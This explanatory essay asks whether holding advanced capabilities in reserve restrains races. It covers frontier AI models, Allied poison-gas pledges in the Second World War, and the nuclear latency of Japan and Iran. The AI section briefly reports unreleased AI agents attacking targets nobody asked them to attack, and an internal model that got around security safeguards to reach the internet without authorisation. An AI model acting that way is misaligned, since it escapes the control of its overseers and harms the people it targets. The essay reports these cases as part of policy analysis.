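# Building Advanced AI Capabilities and Holding Them in Reserve: Can "Not Unless Our Rivals Do" Restrain a Race?

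## What it means to build an AI capability and hold it back

In a reserve posture, a developer or a state builds an advanced capability, says so openly, and promises not to use it unless a stated event occurs, usually a rival's use of something similar. Governments have taken versions of this posture with weapons for most of a century. It became a practical matter for artificial intelligence (AI) only recently, when the leading companies began to hold models well ahead of the ones they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models, now hold such models. A company in that position could keep its model unused and tell its competitors what would lead it to use the model.

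### The four parts

Suppose a company trains a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than anything on the market. It publishes enough test results to convince competitors of this, but gives no customers access and does not use the model in its own work. It then announces that it will hold the model back until a competitor deploys a comparable one. This posture has four parts: building the capability, disclosing it, withholding it, and naming a trigger, the event that releases the holder from its promise.

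A capability is held in reserve only if nobody deploys it, where deployment means any operational use, by outsiders or by the builder. Companies and journalists often use "holding back" more loosely, to mean only that the public cannot have a model. The trigger for ending the reserve is hard to define because both sides need to be able to recognise it. "A rival deploys something similar" leaves open how similar, which rivals count and who decides. A holder who decides alone can declare the condition met whenever that is convenient.

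### What a reserve is not

Declining to build a capability is different from building it and holding it back. If a rival deploys, a developer that declined to build cannot match it until it has trained its own model, and that delay (the breakout time) could be long. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision to put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. That decision postponed a capability that did not yet exist.

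A secret capability also falls outside the definition. It might be useful in a conflict, but it can't restrain rivals beforehand because they don't know it exists.

The hard case is a model that its developer withholds until safeguards are ready, because from outside it can look exactly like a model held in reserve. A promise to withhold a model on these terms is usually called an if-then commitment. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or even development until they are. In the primer's example, the capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and would have a better than 10 percent chance of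 success with the model's help. A developer whose model crosses this line may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Several companies had adopted policies along these lines by 2024, and sixteen had said they would publish one. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, a model that still scored "high" on a risk scale after safeguards could be developed further but not released to users. Such a model, like a reserved one, is finished but unavailable. But better safeguards would lower its score and allow its release whatever competitors did, whereas a reserved model stays unused only as long as competitors show restraint. A competitor therefore gains nothing by showing restraint towards a company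 with an if-then commitment.

Some proposals link one developer's conduct to another's without amounting to a reserve. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain research, and other developers stop too once they are notified. Under a reserve pledge, by contrast, one company's deployment frees the others to deploy.

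### Models, weights and internal use

A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, starts as a very large set of numbers not yet set to useful values. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the next ones slightly better. Pre-training takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Reinforcement learning usually follows, which Mills describes as trial and error with rewards for passing tests. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

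A model's weights are the numbers that remain at the end of training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model and remove its restraints. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites experiments in which researchers cheaply undid the refusal training of models whose weights they had. Theft matters so much for a withheld model because the thief gets the capability without the safeguards.

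External release means giving people outside the developer access to the model, usually through a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Internal use means that a developer uses its own unreleased model for real work. Mills gives two examples from 2026: an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Although the public had access to neither model, both companies had deployed them in the sense that matters for a reserve.

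The internal use that matters most to a race is AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). A company could withhold its best model from every customer, use it to develop a successor, and pull further ahead of its rivals while appearing to hold back. Part of the late-2026 argument over whether to keep the strongest models internal permanently concerns this kind of use.

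An AI model held in reserve differs in several ways from a nuclear warhead, the natural comparison. A second warhead needs about as much fissile material as the first, while a model's weights can be copied with almost no extra resources. As many copies can run at once as the available chips allow. Quartz describes Amodei's favourite image for where this leads, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of systems work in coordination at machine speed. That is a forecast, but a smaller version has already happened. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named partly for a site that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents acted together to attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The models responsible were unreleased, and they acted without anyone deciding to take them out of reserve, which no warhead has ever done.

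The world would notice a nuclear detonation, but a builder can use a withheld model without any outsider noticing. A data centre running the model for research looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

### The case for and the case against

The argument for a reserve is that it reduces the fear of coming second. A developer may rush out a model it considers dangerous because it expects a competitor to do the same and thinks the first to deploy will take most of the gains. If the developer already has an equivalent model in reserve, it risks less by waiting, because it could respond to a competitor's deployment within days. The competitor can see this too, so it has less reason to deploy first.

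The technology commentator Kristjan Port made a similar argument in September 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner’s dilemma* (2026), Port argued that a market leader would risk slowing down only if it could restrain competitors with an even more powerful model. He also noted that parties who expect to meet again can do well by cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. A reserve pledge is roughly a public offer to follow this strategy. But this reasoning depends on a late response still being effective. If the first developer to deploy gains a lasting advantage, such as by locking in customers or using the model to train a better one, a rival that deploys a few days later may not be able to catch up.

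Critics can answer that building the reserve is already racing. Anthropic's strategy raises the same problem, although it is not a reserve, because the company builds at the frontier partly to pull other companies towards safer practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further, arguing that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, it induces others to race too. Amodei defends the strategy by arguing that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first.

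Much of this disagreement is about what the rivals would have done without the reserve. If they were going to build the capability anyway, the holder of the reserve has sped up the race only a little and has gained some influence over what happens next. But the reserve has helped to create the threat it was meant to protect against if the rivals were following the leader.

Disclosing a withheld capability also carries risks. Competitors learn that the goal is reachable, which helps them decide where to spend their research budgets, and published test results may hint at the method. Disclosure can also alarm a rival government. If it learns of a withheld cyber capability, it has only the holder's promise not to use it, and might reasonably speed up its own programme. The holder can limit how much it reveals, but a rival that knows too little has no reason to show restraint.

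### Four questions to ask of every case

These arguments leave four things to find out about any reserve, whether it consists of gas shells or model weights.

A commitment is credible when others believe it because whoever made it can't break it or would suffer for doing so. For a reserve to work, rivals must believe both that the holder will wait as long as they do and that it will deploy if they don't. Companies' record on waiting is not encouraging. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That pledge was an if-then commitment, and it gave way under competition. A reserve pledge explicitly depends on what competitors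 do, which might make it more durable or might just make it easier to abandon.

A capability held in reserve can leak through stolen weights, departing employees, or distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the outputs of the first to copy its abilities. Even perfect security would not keep the capability exclusive forever. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, any given set of AI capabilities will get cheaper and easier to produce over time, allowing more players to develop them.

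To check that a company is honouring a commitment to hold back a capability, outsiders would have to verify that it is not using the capability and also whether the trigger has occurred, which may mean looking inside a different company or country. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators, from organisations such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. He cites as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to giving this access. It helps evaluators verify that a company is not using the capability, but an evaluator at Anthropic learns little about what a competitor is running.

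Whether a reserve would slow the race or speed it up has to be estimated from models and judgement, because no one can observe how the race would have gone otherwise. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effects of some related measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland's median estimate is that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. If a company barred each new model from AI research for its first 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Extending the wait to 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland says the uncertainty is wide, but on these estimates a reserve that let the builder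 use its model for research would give up a good part of the available delay.

### Whether anyone has made the pledge for AI

As of early December 2026, no developer or state appears to have made the complete pledge, though one government could have made it to another in private. The best-known public commitments each lack at least one of the four parts, most often the trigger.

Anthropic's new waiting period comes closest to holding a capability back in one respect, because it restricts the company that built the model. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though other internal uses are allowed. The restriction then ends, whatever competitors have done. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to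 slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, but Lotz notes that it did so after an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that month that the company might slow down and seek coordination with other labs, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, which also warned of antitrust obstacles. That offer is nearly the opposite of a reserve, because OpenAI hopes its restraint will spread, while the holder of a reserve warns that it will end its restraint if a rival deploys. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace on 12 September,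 but this was not a promise about any particular finished model.

The closest example involving a state is the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

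A trigger that depends on rivals appears in the literature on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", under which a developer may stop adhering if someone outside the commitments "is close to building more capable models than ours". This would free the developer from its safety promises well before the rival had deployed anything. Two developers outside each other's commitments could both invoke such a clause if each saw the other approaching the frontier, even though neither had used a dangerous model yet.

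## Poison gas in the Second World War: stockpiled and not used

No AI developer has made the complete pledge, but Britain and the United States made one about poison gas during the Second World War. They built stocks of it, said publicly that they were ready to use it, and promised not to unless an enemy used it first. Germany and Japan also had gas. Apart from a few isolated or disputed incidents, none of the four used it against the others' forces.

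Neither side showed restraint in the First World War. Between 1915 and 1918 they used at least 28 gases and 16 mixtures, according to *The Chemical Warfare Service* (Kleber and Birdsell, 1966), a volume of the US Army's official history. American planners later ranked mustard gas first among them. It is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs and can contaminate ground for days, so it suits a defender better than an advancing army.

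### A ban that became a promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibited the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war (a later treaty banned possession of bacteriological weapons). *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) quotes the operative text, in which the parties agreed "to be bound as between themselves". The protocol therefore did not prohibit a party from using these weapons against a country that had not joined.

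The Protocol did not ban developing, making or storing gas, and it contained no means of verification, as Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War* explains. Many governments also attached reservations when they ratified. France set the pattern in May 1926 by declaring that the Protocol would stop binding it towards any enemy that broke the rules or whose allies did. With enough reservations of this kind, the ban on use became an agreement not to use gas first. A government could lawfully stockpile as much gas as it liked for retaliation.

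The United States signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service through most of the 1920s, campaigned against ratification with allies in Congress, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* credits them with stopping ratification in the Senate. President Franklin Roosevelt could therefore have ordered first use of gas without breaking any treaty, but his own policy held the country back.

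### The pledges of 1942 and 1943

The British pledge began as a private promise to an ally. The Soviet ambassador had told Prime Minister Winston Churchill that Germany might use gas in its spring offensive. In *W. Churchill to J. V. Stalin* (1942), a secret message that reached Moscow on 21 March, Churchill promised to treat the use of gas on Russia as if it had been used on Britain, and mentioned "an immense store of gas bombs".

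Churchill made the threat public on 10 May. In *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War* (1942), he said Britain would retaliate for "the unprovoked use of poison gas against our Russian ally", but only "if we are satisfied" that Hitler had done it, which left the judgement to Britain. Britain would then use its air power to carry gas warfare "on the largest possible scale" against military objectives in Germany. Churchill added that Britain would not use gas unless Germany used it first. The historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, in *Pressing at the Limits*, quotes a harsher version from Allied staff papers, in which the targets are the "towns and cities of Germany".

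Roosevelt gave his first warning on 5 June 1942, when Japan was reportedly already using gas against China. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Welles)* records that China's foreign minister had asked Washington to threaten Japan with retaliation. *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* promises retaliation "in kind and in full measure" if Japan "persists" in using gas against China or any other of the United Nations, as the Allies called themselves.

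Roosevelt followed with a general pledge on 8 June 1943 that the United States would never use gas first and would treat gas used against any of the United Nations as gas used against itself. *Gas Warfare*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that week digitised by Papers Past, gives his condition for retaliating as "any use of gas by any of the Axis Powers". The United States would then attack munition centres, seaports and other military objectives throughout the country that had used it.

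In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small group that the main Jewish organisations disowned, asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with retaliation in kind unless it stopped killing Jews in gas chambers. The request tested whether the pledges to retaliate against "any use" of gas covered these killings. Moon found that the Chiefs' advisers expected such a threat to fail, which would leave the Allies to start an unrestricted gas war while the killing went on. The Chiefs replied only that the matter lay outside their competence. Moon concludes that the pledges had always covered members of a military coalition, and that the Jews of occupied Europe had no government in that coalition.

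Japan's conduct in China also strained the pledge. Chinese forces kept reporting gas attacks after June 1942, but the United States never retaliated. Kleber and Birdsell judge that at first the swift retaliation Roosevelt threatened in 1942 "would have been impossible" because American stocks overseas were so small.

### What each side knew

The Allies disclosed that they had gas and roughly how they would deliver it. A Chemical Warfare Service bulletin issued the day after Roosevelt's pledge listed bombs, shells, mines, grenades and aircraft spray tanks. It did not give the number close enough to use against an enemy. Even from late 1943, American forces had only enough gas bombs for fourteen days in Europe and five days of operations in the south-west Pacific. Commanders counted on aircraft and fast ships to bring more.

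According to Kleber and Birdsell, German leaders overestimated this capability, so the vagueness helped the Americans. Outside inspectors counting bombs in 1942 would have shown that the threat was hollow. But the vagueness also made the promise of restraint harder to believe. The Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported Berlin radio's response to Roosevelt, which was that the "Anglo-Saxons" always wanted an alibi for using forbidden weapons.

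Germany kept its most powerful gas secret. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, discovered tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Tabun is a nerve agent. It blocks the enzyme that lets muscles relax after a nerve signal, so a victim can suffocate within minutes. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the war, and the Allies had no comparable gas.

The Allies also did not know that tabun existed. British and American intelligence picked up rumours of a new German gas but did not learn its composition or toxicity until troops captured munitions at the end of the war. Tabun therefore did not deter the Allies, and any caution they showed was a response to mustard and phosgene, the older gases they knew Germany could make.

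The Germans apparently believed that the Allies had also discovered new gases. By some accounts, German chemists noticed that related compounds were no longer appearing in American journals and attributed this to military secrecy. In 1943 an IG Farben director reportedly told Hitler that the other side could probably make tabun too. If so, a mistaken belief in an Allied nerve agent helped to restrain Germany, although Germany's own nerve agent restrained no one. It is hard to say how much this belief mattered, since German leaders had other reasons to fear Allied retaliation.

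### Bari, December 1943

A stock kept for retaliation has to be near the front, and the Allies moved theirs in secret. Before the landings on the Italian mainland, intelligence officers feared that Germany would use gas. Kleber and Birdsell write that the Allies therefore brought in retaliatory stocks "too soon". On the night of 2 December 1943, German bombers attacked the port of Bari and sank ships including the American freighter *John Harvey*. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, it was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs of 100 pounds each.

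An offshore breeze blew most of the vapour out to sea. The rest of the mustard dissolved in the fuel oil floating on the harbour, and survivors came out of the water soaked in it. The doctors treating them did not know there was gas in the port. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy* counts 628 mustard cases among more than 800 people in hospital after the raid, and 69 deaths due wholly or partly to the gas. The Australian society gives 617 known cases and about 100 deaths among servicemen and merchant seamen. It also cites an estimate of 1,000 civilian casualties, but nobody recorded how many civilians died.

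Secrecy made the injuries worse. By the Australian account, almost a week passed before a specialist identified the gas, and the port authorities would not say anything without permission from their superiors. According to the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), Churchill was especially insistent on hiding the role of mustard gas, and the public learned of the raid but not of the gas.

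People at Bari first assumed that the Germans had dropped the gas, which was close to the event that the Allies had said would make them use their own gas bombs. A bomb casing with American markings, recovered from the harbour bed, showed that the gas was American. A holder's accident with its own weapons can look like a rival's first use, and Bari shows how long it may take to tell the two apart.

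### Churchill asks about going first

Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944. On 6 July Churchill asked his Chiefs of Staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain. He wanted to be sure either that it was a matter of life or death or that it would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed the moral objection, writing that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic" when everybody had used gas in the First World War.

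At the end of the month, the military planners advised against using gas. They thought it would not be decisive and, after the first surprise, would slow the Allied armies in Normandy, which needed to move. They also expected Germany to retaliate with gas against those armies and British cities. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

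Churchill had told the world in 1942 that Britain was "firmly resolved" not to use gas first, but he treated that resolve as conditional, and he was not alone. In the summer of 1940, British commanders had planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches, whether or not Germany had used gas. Britain's threat to retaliate was probably sincere. Britain kept its promise to wait because, each time anyone reconsidered it, either waiting also looked like the better military choice or the occasion to use gas never came.

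### Why the restraint held

The best evidence that fear of retaliation mattered comes from wars in which the victim could not retaliate. Italy dropped and sprayed mustard on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas in China. The wartime American and Chinese files that Wakabayashi examined describe large operations between 1937 and 1941 with mustard, chlorine and lewisite, another blistering agent. Kleber and Birdsell mention only "isolated cases", but Wakabayashi notes that later research supports the files' overall reliability.

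Japan is the most informative case because its army behaved differently towards different enemies. A wartime intelligence report in the History Commons collection found that Japanese commanders facing British and American forces could not use gas on their own authority. They also needed special orders to use certain smoke bombs, in case the other side mistook the smoke for gas. According to the report, this was because Allied aircraft could gas Japan's ill-equipped civilians, while Japan could not reach British or American ones. In February 1944 Japan pledged through the Vatican's representative in Washington not to use gas, provided that the United States held back too (*Assurance by the Japanese Government that it would not use poison gas*, 1944).

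Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why gas was not used. The same governments had reason to fear retaliation for bombing cities and sinking merchant ships without warning, yet they did both. Legro points instead to military culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about how to fight. Armies that had no place for gas in their way of war did not press for it. Kleber and Birdsell provide plenty of support for this. The German High Command planned around fast movement, which gas would have hampered, and in the United States gas had "no advocates in high places." One American operations officer in the First World War had demanded written assurance that a supporting gas attack would not cause a single friendly casualty.

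But an advancing army had good practical reasons to dislike gas, whatever its culture. A fairer test is a case where gas would clearly have helped, as in June 1944. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landing force, believed that a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive. Germany did not use it, but by then Allied bombers controlled the skies over German cities, whose people had little protective clothing, so fear of retaliation explains that choice at least as well as culture does. Culture does more to explain Germany's restraint from 1939 to 1941, when it was winning and Britain had little to retaliate with, although Germany's own stocks were also small then.

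Another political scientist, Richard Price, attributes the restraint to a moral taboo. *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traces how diplomacy and politics singled gas out as illegitimate, although shells and bombs could be just as cruel. Roosevelt plainly felt the taboo. When he vetoed a 1937 bill that would have given the Chemical Warfare Service a grander name, he called the use of chemicals in war "inhuman". Churchill's complaint about the parsons suggests that the taboo had political force even for someone who did not share it.

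But the taboo was narrow. Reports quoted in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* found that the British public generally approved of Churchill's warning that Britain would answer gas with gas. Hitler personally disliked gas as a battlefield weapon, yet his government murdered millions of people with it. Price's account allows for some of this, since Europeans had long applied their rules of "civilised" warfare selectively. The taboo therefore gave little protection to those not counted as "civilised", including Ethiopia and China. It probably had most of its effect earlier, by leaving armies with small stocks and little enthusiasm for gas when the war began. From 1943 on, fear of retaliation explains more of the restraint than the taboo does.

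### Restraint and the growth of stocks

The pledges did nothing to limit production, and the American one added to the pressure to produce more. Moon writes that after Roosevelt promised "full and swift" retaliation in June 1943, the Joint Chiefs struggled to build an arsenal that could deliver it, and were still behind in the summer of 1944. Britain renewed its warning in April 1943 and, as an earlier Papers Past report shows, boasted that its resources had "greatly increased" in a year. Germany had almost no gas at the start of the war but enough for defensive use near the end.

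Much of this would have happened without any pledge, because every power feared that the others would start. Each side armed against gas attacks that the other was not planning, and neither could check the other's plans. Kleber and Birdsell think the Allies could have abandoned a large part of their preparations if they had known German and Japanese intentions. But they also think that less preparation might have tempted Germany to use gas on the Normandy beaches.

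Germany's secret reserve of nerve agents passed to its enemies when it lost the war. They captured tabun, the plants that made it and some of the chemists, and within about ten years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all had their own nerve-agent programmes.

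## Nuclear latency: Japan, Iran and the ability to build a bomb quickly

A state with nuclear latency has the materials, plants and skills to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. It stops a step earlier than the wartime powers that promised to hold back poison gas, which already had bombs filled with it. Some latent states say little about this ability, and others use it openly. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) quotes him as saying that the choice "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". His warning resembles a pledge to hold a weapon in reserve unless attacked, except that Yugoslavia would have had to build the weapon after the attack.

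### How a fuel industry gives a state latency

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material, and the plants that make reactor fuel can also make it. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb typically uses about 90 percent. To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge changes the mixture very little, so a plant links many of them into a cascade. To move from reactor fuel to bomb material, operators can rearrange the cascades or pass the gas through them again.

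Plutonium is a second route to a bomb. A running reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. The owner can then use the plutonium in new fuel or in a weapon.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

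### A breakout time, worked through

Nuclear analysts usually define breakout time as the time a state needs to produce one significant quantity of fissile material. This excludes the time needed to make the weapon itself, which could be from a few months to well over a year.

Most of the enrichment effort comes early. In natural uranium, one atom in about 140 is uranium-235. By 4 percent, the plant has already removed about 115 of those 140 atoms, and by 60 percent fewer than two are left. Analysts measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of leftovers, the work is

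$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each.

In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Producing a significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment, or 27.8 kilograms, would have taken 48.6 kilograms of this stock and about 62 SWU, assuming the leftovers were 20 percent uranium-235. The whole stock was enough for nine such batches. Iran's IR-6 centrifuge does roughly 5 SWU a year, so one cascade of 170 machines would have finished a batch in about 27 days, and ten cascades in less than three. Starting from natural uranium, each batch would have taken about 5,400 SWU, so Iran had already done about 99 percent of the work. These are ideal figures, and rearranging the cascades would have added some time.

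### Japan's declared plutonium

Japan needs no time to produce a significant quantity because it already has the material. Its government reported owning about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. About 8.6 tonnes of this, more than a thousand significant quantities, was in Japan, and the rest was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. Plutonium from power reactors can be used in a weapon, though less easily than plutonium made for the purpose. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb range from about six months to several years.

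Japan has repeatedly promised not to build nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976, and since 1967 its governments have declared that Japan will not possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them on its territory. It publishes its plutonium holdings every year, and IAEA inspectors check the domestic stock with cameras, seals and measurements. But an internal Foreign Ministry paper of 1969 recommended that Japan stay unarmed for the time being while keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons.

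Japan names no trigger. Other governments have to guess what would change its policy, and the usual guess is the loss of American protection.

### Iran from the 2015 agreement to late 2026

Iran developed its latency under much more suspicion. In August 2003, the IAEA announced that inspectors had found traces of highly enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, according to a timeline from the American broadcaster KTVZ. Iran blamed contaminated imported equipment. The agency later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapon design before the end of 2003.

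Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers aimed to keep its breakout time at a year or more for a decade. It let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which could do about 4,500 SWU a year. It also capped the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent, which would have saved Iran about 900 of the 5,400 SWU needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The other 4,500 would have taken about a year. Inspectors watched the plants closely enough to notice an attempt to build a bomb early, so other governments would have had most of that year to respond.

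President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent. It called these steps reversible and offered to undo them in return for sanctions relief. By 2024 American officials estimated its breakout time at a week or two.

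On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by that November. Its board then passed a resolution demanding fuller cooperation. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

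Diplomacy in 2026 went no better. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* cites officials familiar with an Iranian proposal of 26 February, who said that Iran had offered to pause enrichment for several years, stop accumulating enriched uranium gas and accept broad inspection. The United States and Israel attacked again two days later. In June the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran reaffirmed in it that it would never "procure or develop nuclear weapons", and the two sides agreed at a minimum to dilute the enriched stock inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Fighting resumed within two weeks. In late November there was still no final deal, and Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to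 end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) reported that Iran continued to refuse to send its enriched uranium abroad.

The figure of 440.9 kilograms is now nearly eighteen months old. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stock's current size, composition or location. According to Reuters, the agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran can still reach its uranium and has one working cascade like the one in the example, it could produce enough uranium for a bomb about once a month, a possibility inspectors could have ruled out in 2016.

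### Why one was tolerated and the other attacked

Japan has far more bomb material than Iran, so the amount can't explain the difference. Openness explains part of the difference. Japan built its plants in view of inspectors, whereas an exile group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed a second, dug into a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. The stated purposes also differ. Japan plans to burn its plutonium as reactor fuel, although it has done this so slowly that China regularly complains about the stock. Iran had no convincing civilian need for hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

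But openness did not protect Iran. The United States abandoned the 2015 agreement while Iran was under the most thorough inspections it had ever accepted. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon, although Israel said it had evidence of recent progress towards one.

Politics explains more of why Japan was tolerated while the United States and Israel bombed Iran. Japan is an American ally and hosts American troops. The alliance gives it less reason to build a bomb, and would give Washington great influence over it if it tried. Iran was hostile to both countries that bombed it, and its leaders had long called for the end of the Israeli state. But an alliance alone did not guarantee tolerance. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons work, and threatened to withdraw support if they refused.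 Japan had an open programme as well as an alliance, whereas Iran in 2025 had no American alliance and a programme that was not fully open.

Fuhrmann's account of deterrence helps explain why Iran's latency failed to protect it. Iran needed Israel and the United States to believe that it would build a bomb if they attacked and would not build one if they didn't. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent made the threat more believable, but also made it harder to believe that Iran would hold back if left alone. An Israeli government convinced that Iran would build a bomb anyway saw waiting as more dangerous than attacking.

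It is unclear how well such attacks work. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the raid turned a drifting effort into a determined secret weapons programme. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed there in 2007. The attacks on Iran have set back its enrichment but have also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. The *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) from JINSA, a pro-Israel think tank in Washington, concludes that far more is unknown now than when the 2015 agreement took effect.

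Inspections now look risky to Iran because a record of its nuclear plants could help an attacker choose targets. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss resuming inspections while President Trump threatens to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also insists that the agency keep what it learns confidential, according to the article.

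### What the statistics show

Japan and Iran are too few cases to show whether latency usually protects the country that has it, so political scientists have looked for patterns across all the countries that have had it. In 2015, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could identify from 1939 to 2012. They searched the records of the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, 21 of which had built at least one plant in secret. Only 10 of the 31 countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

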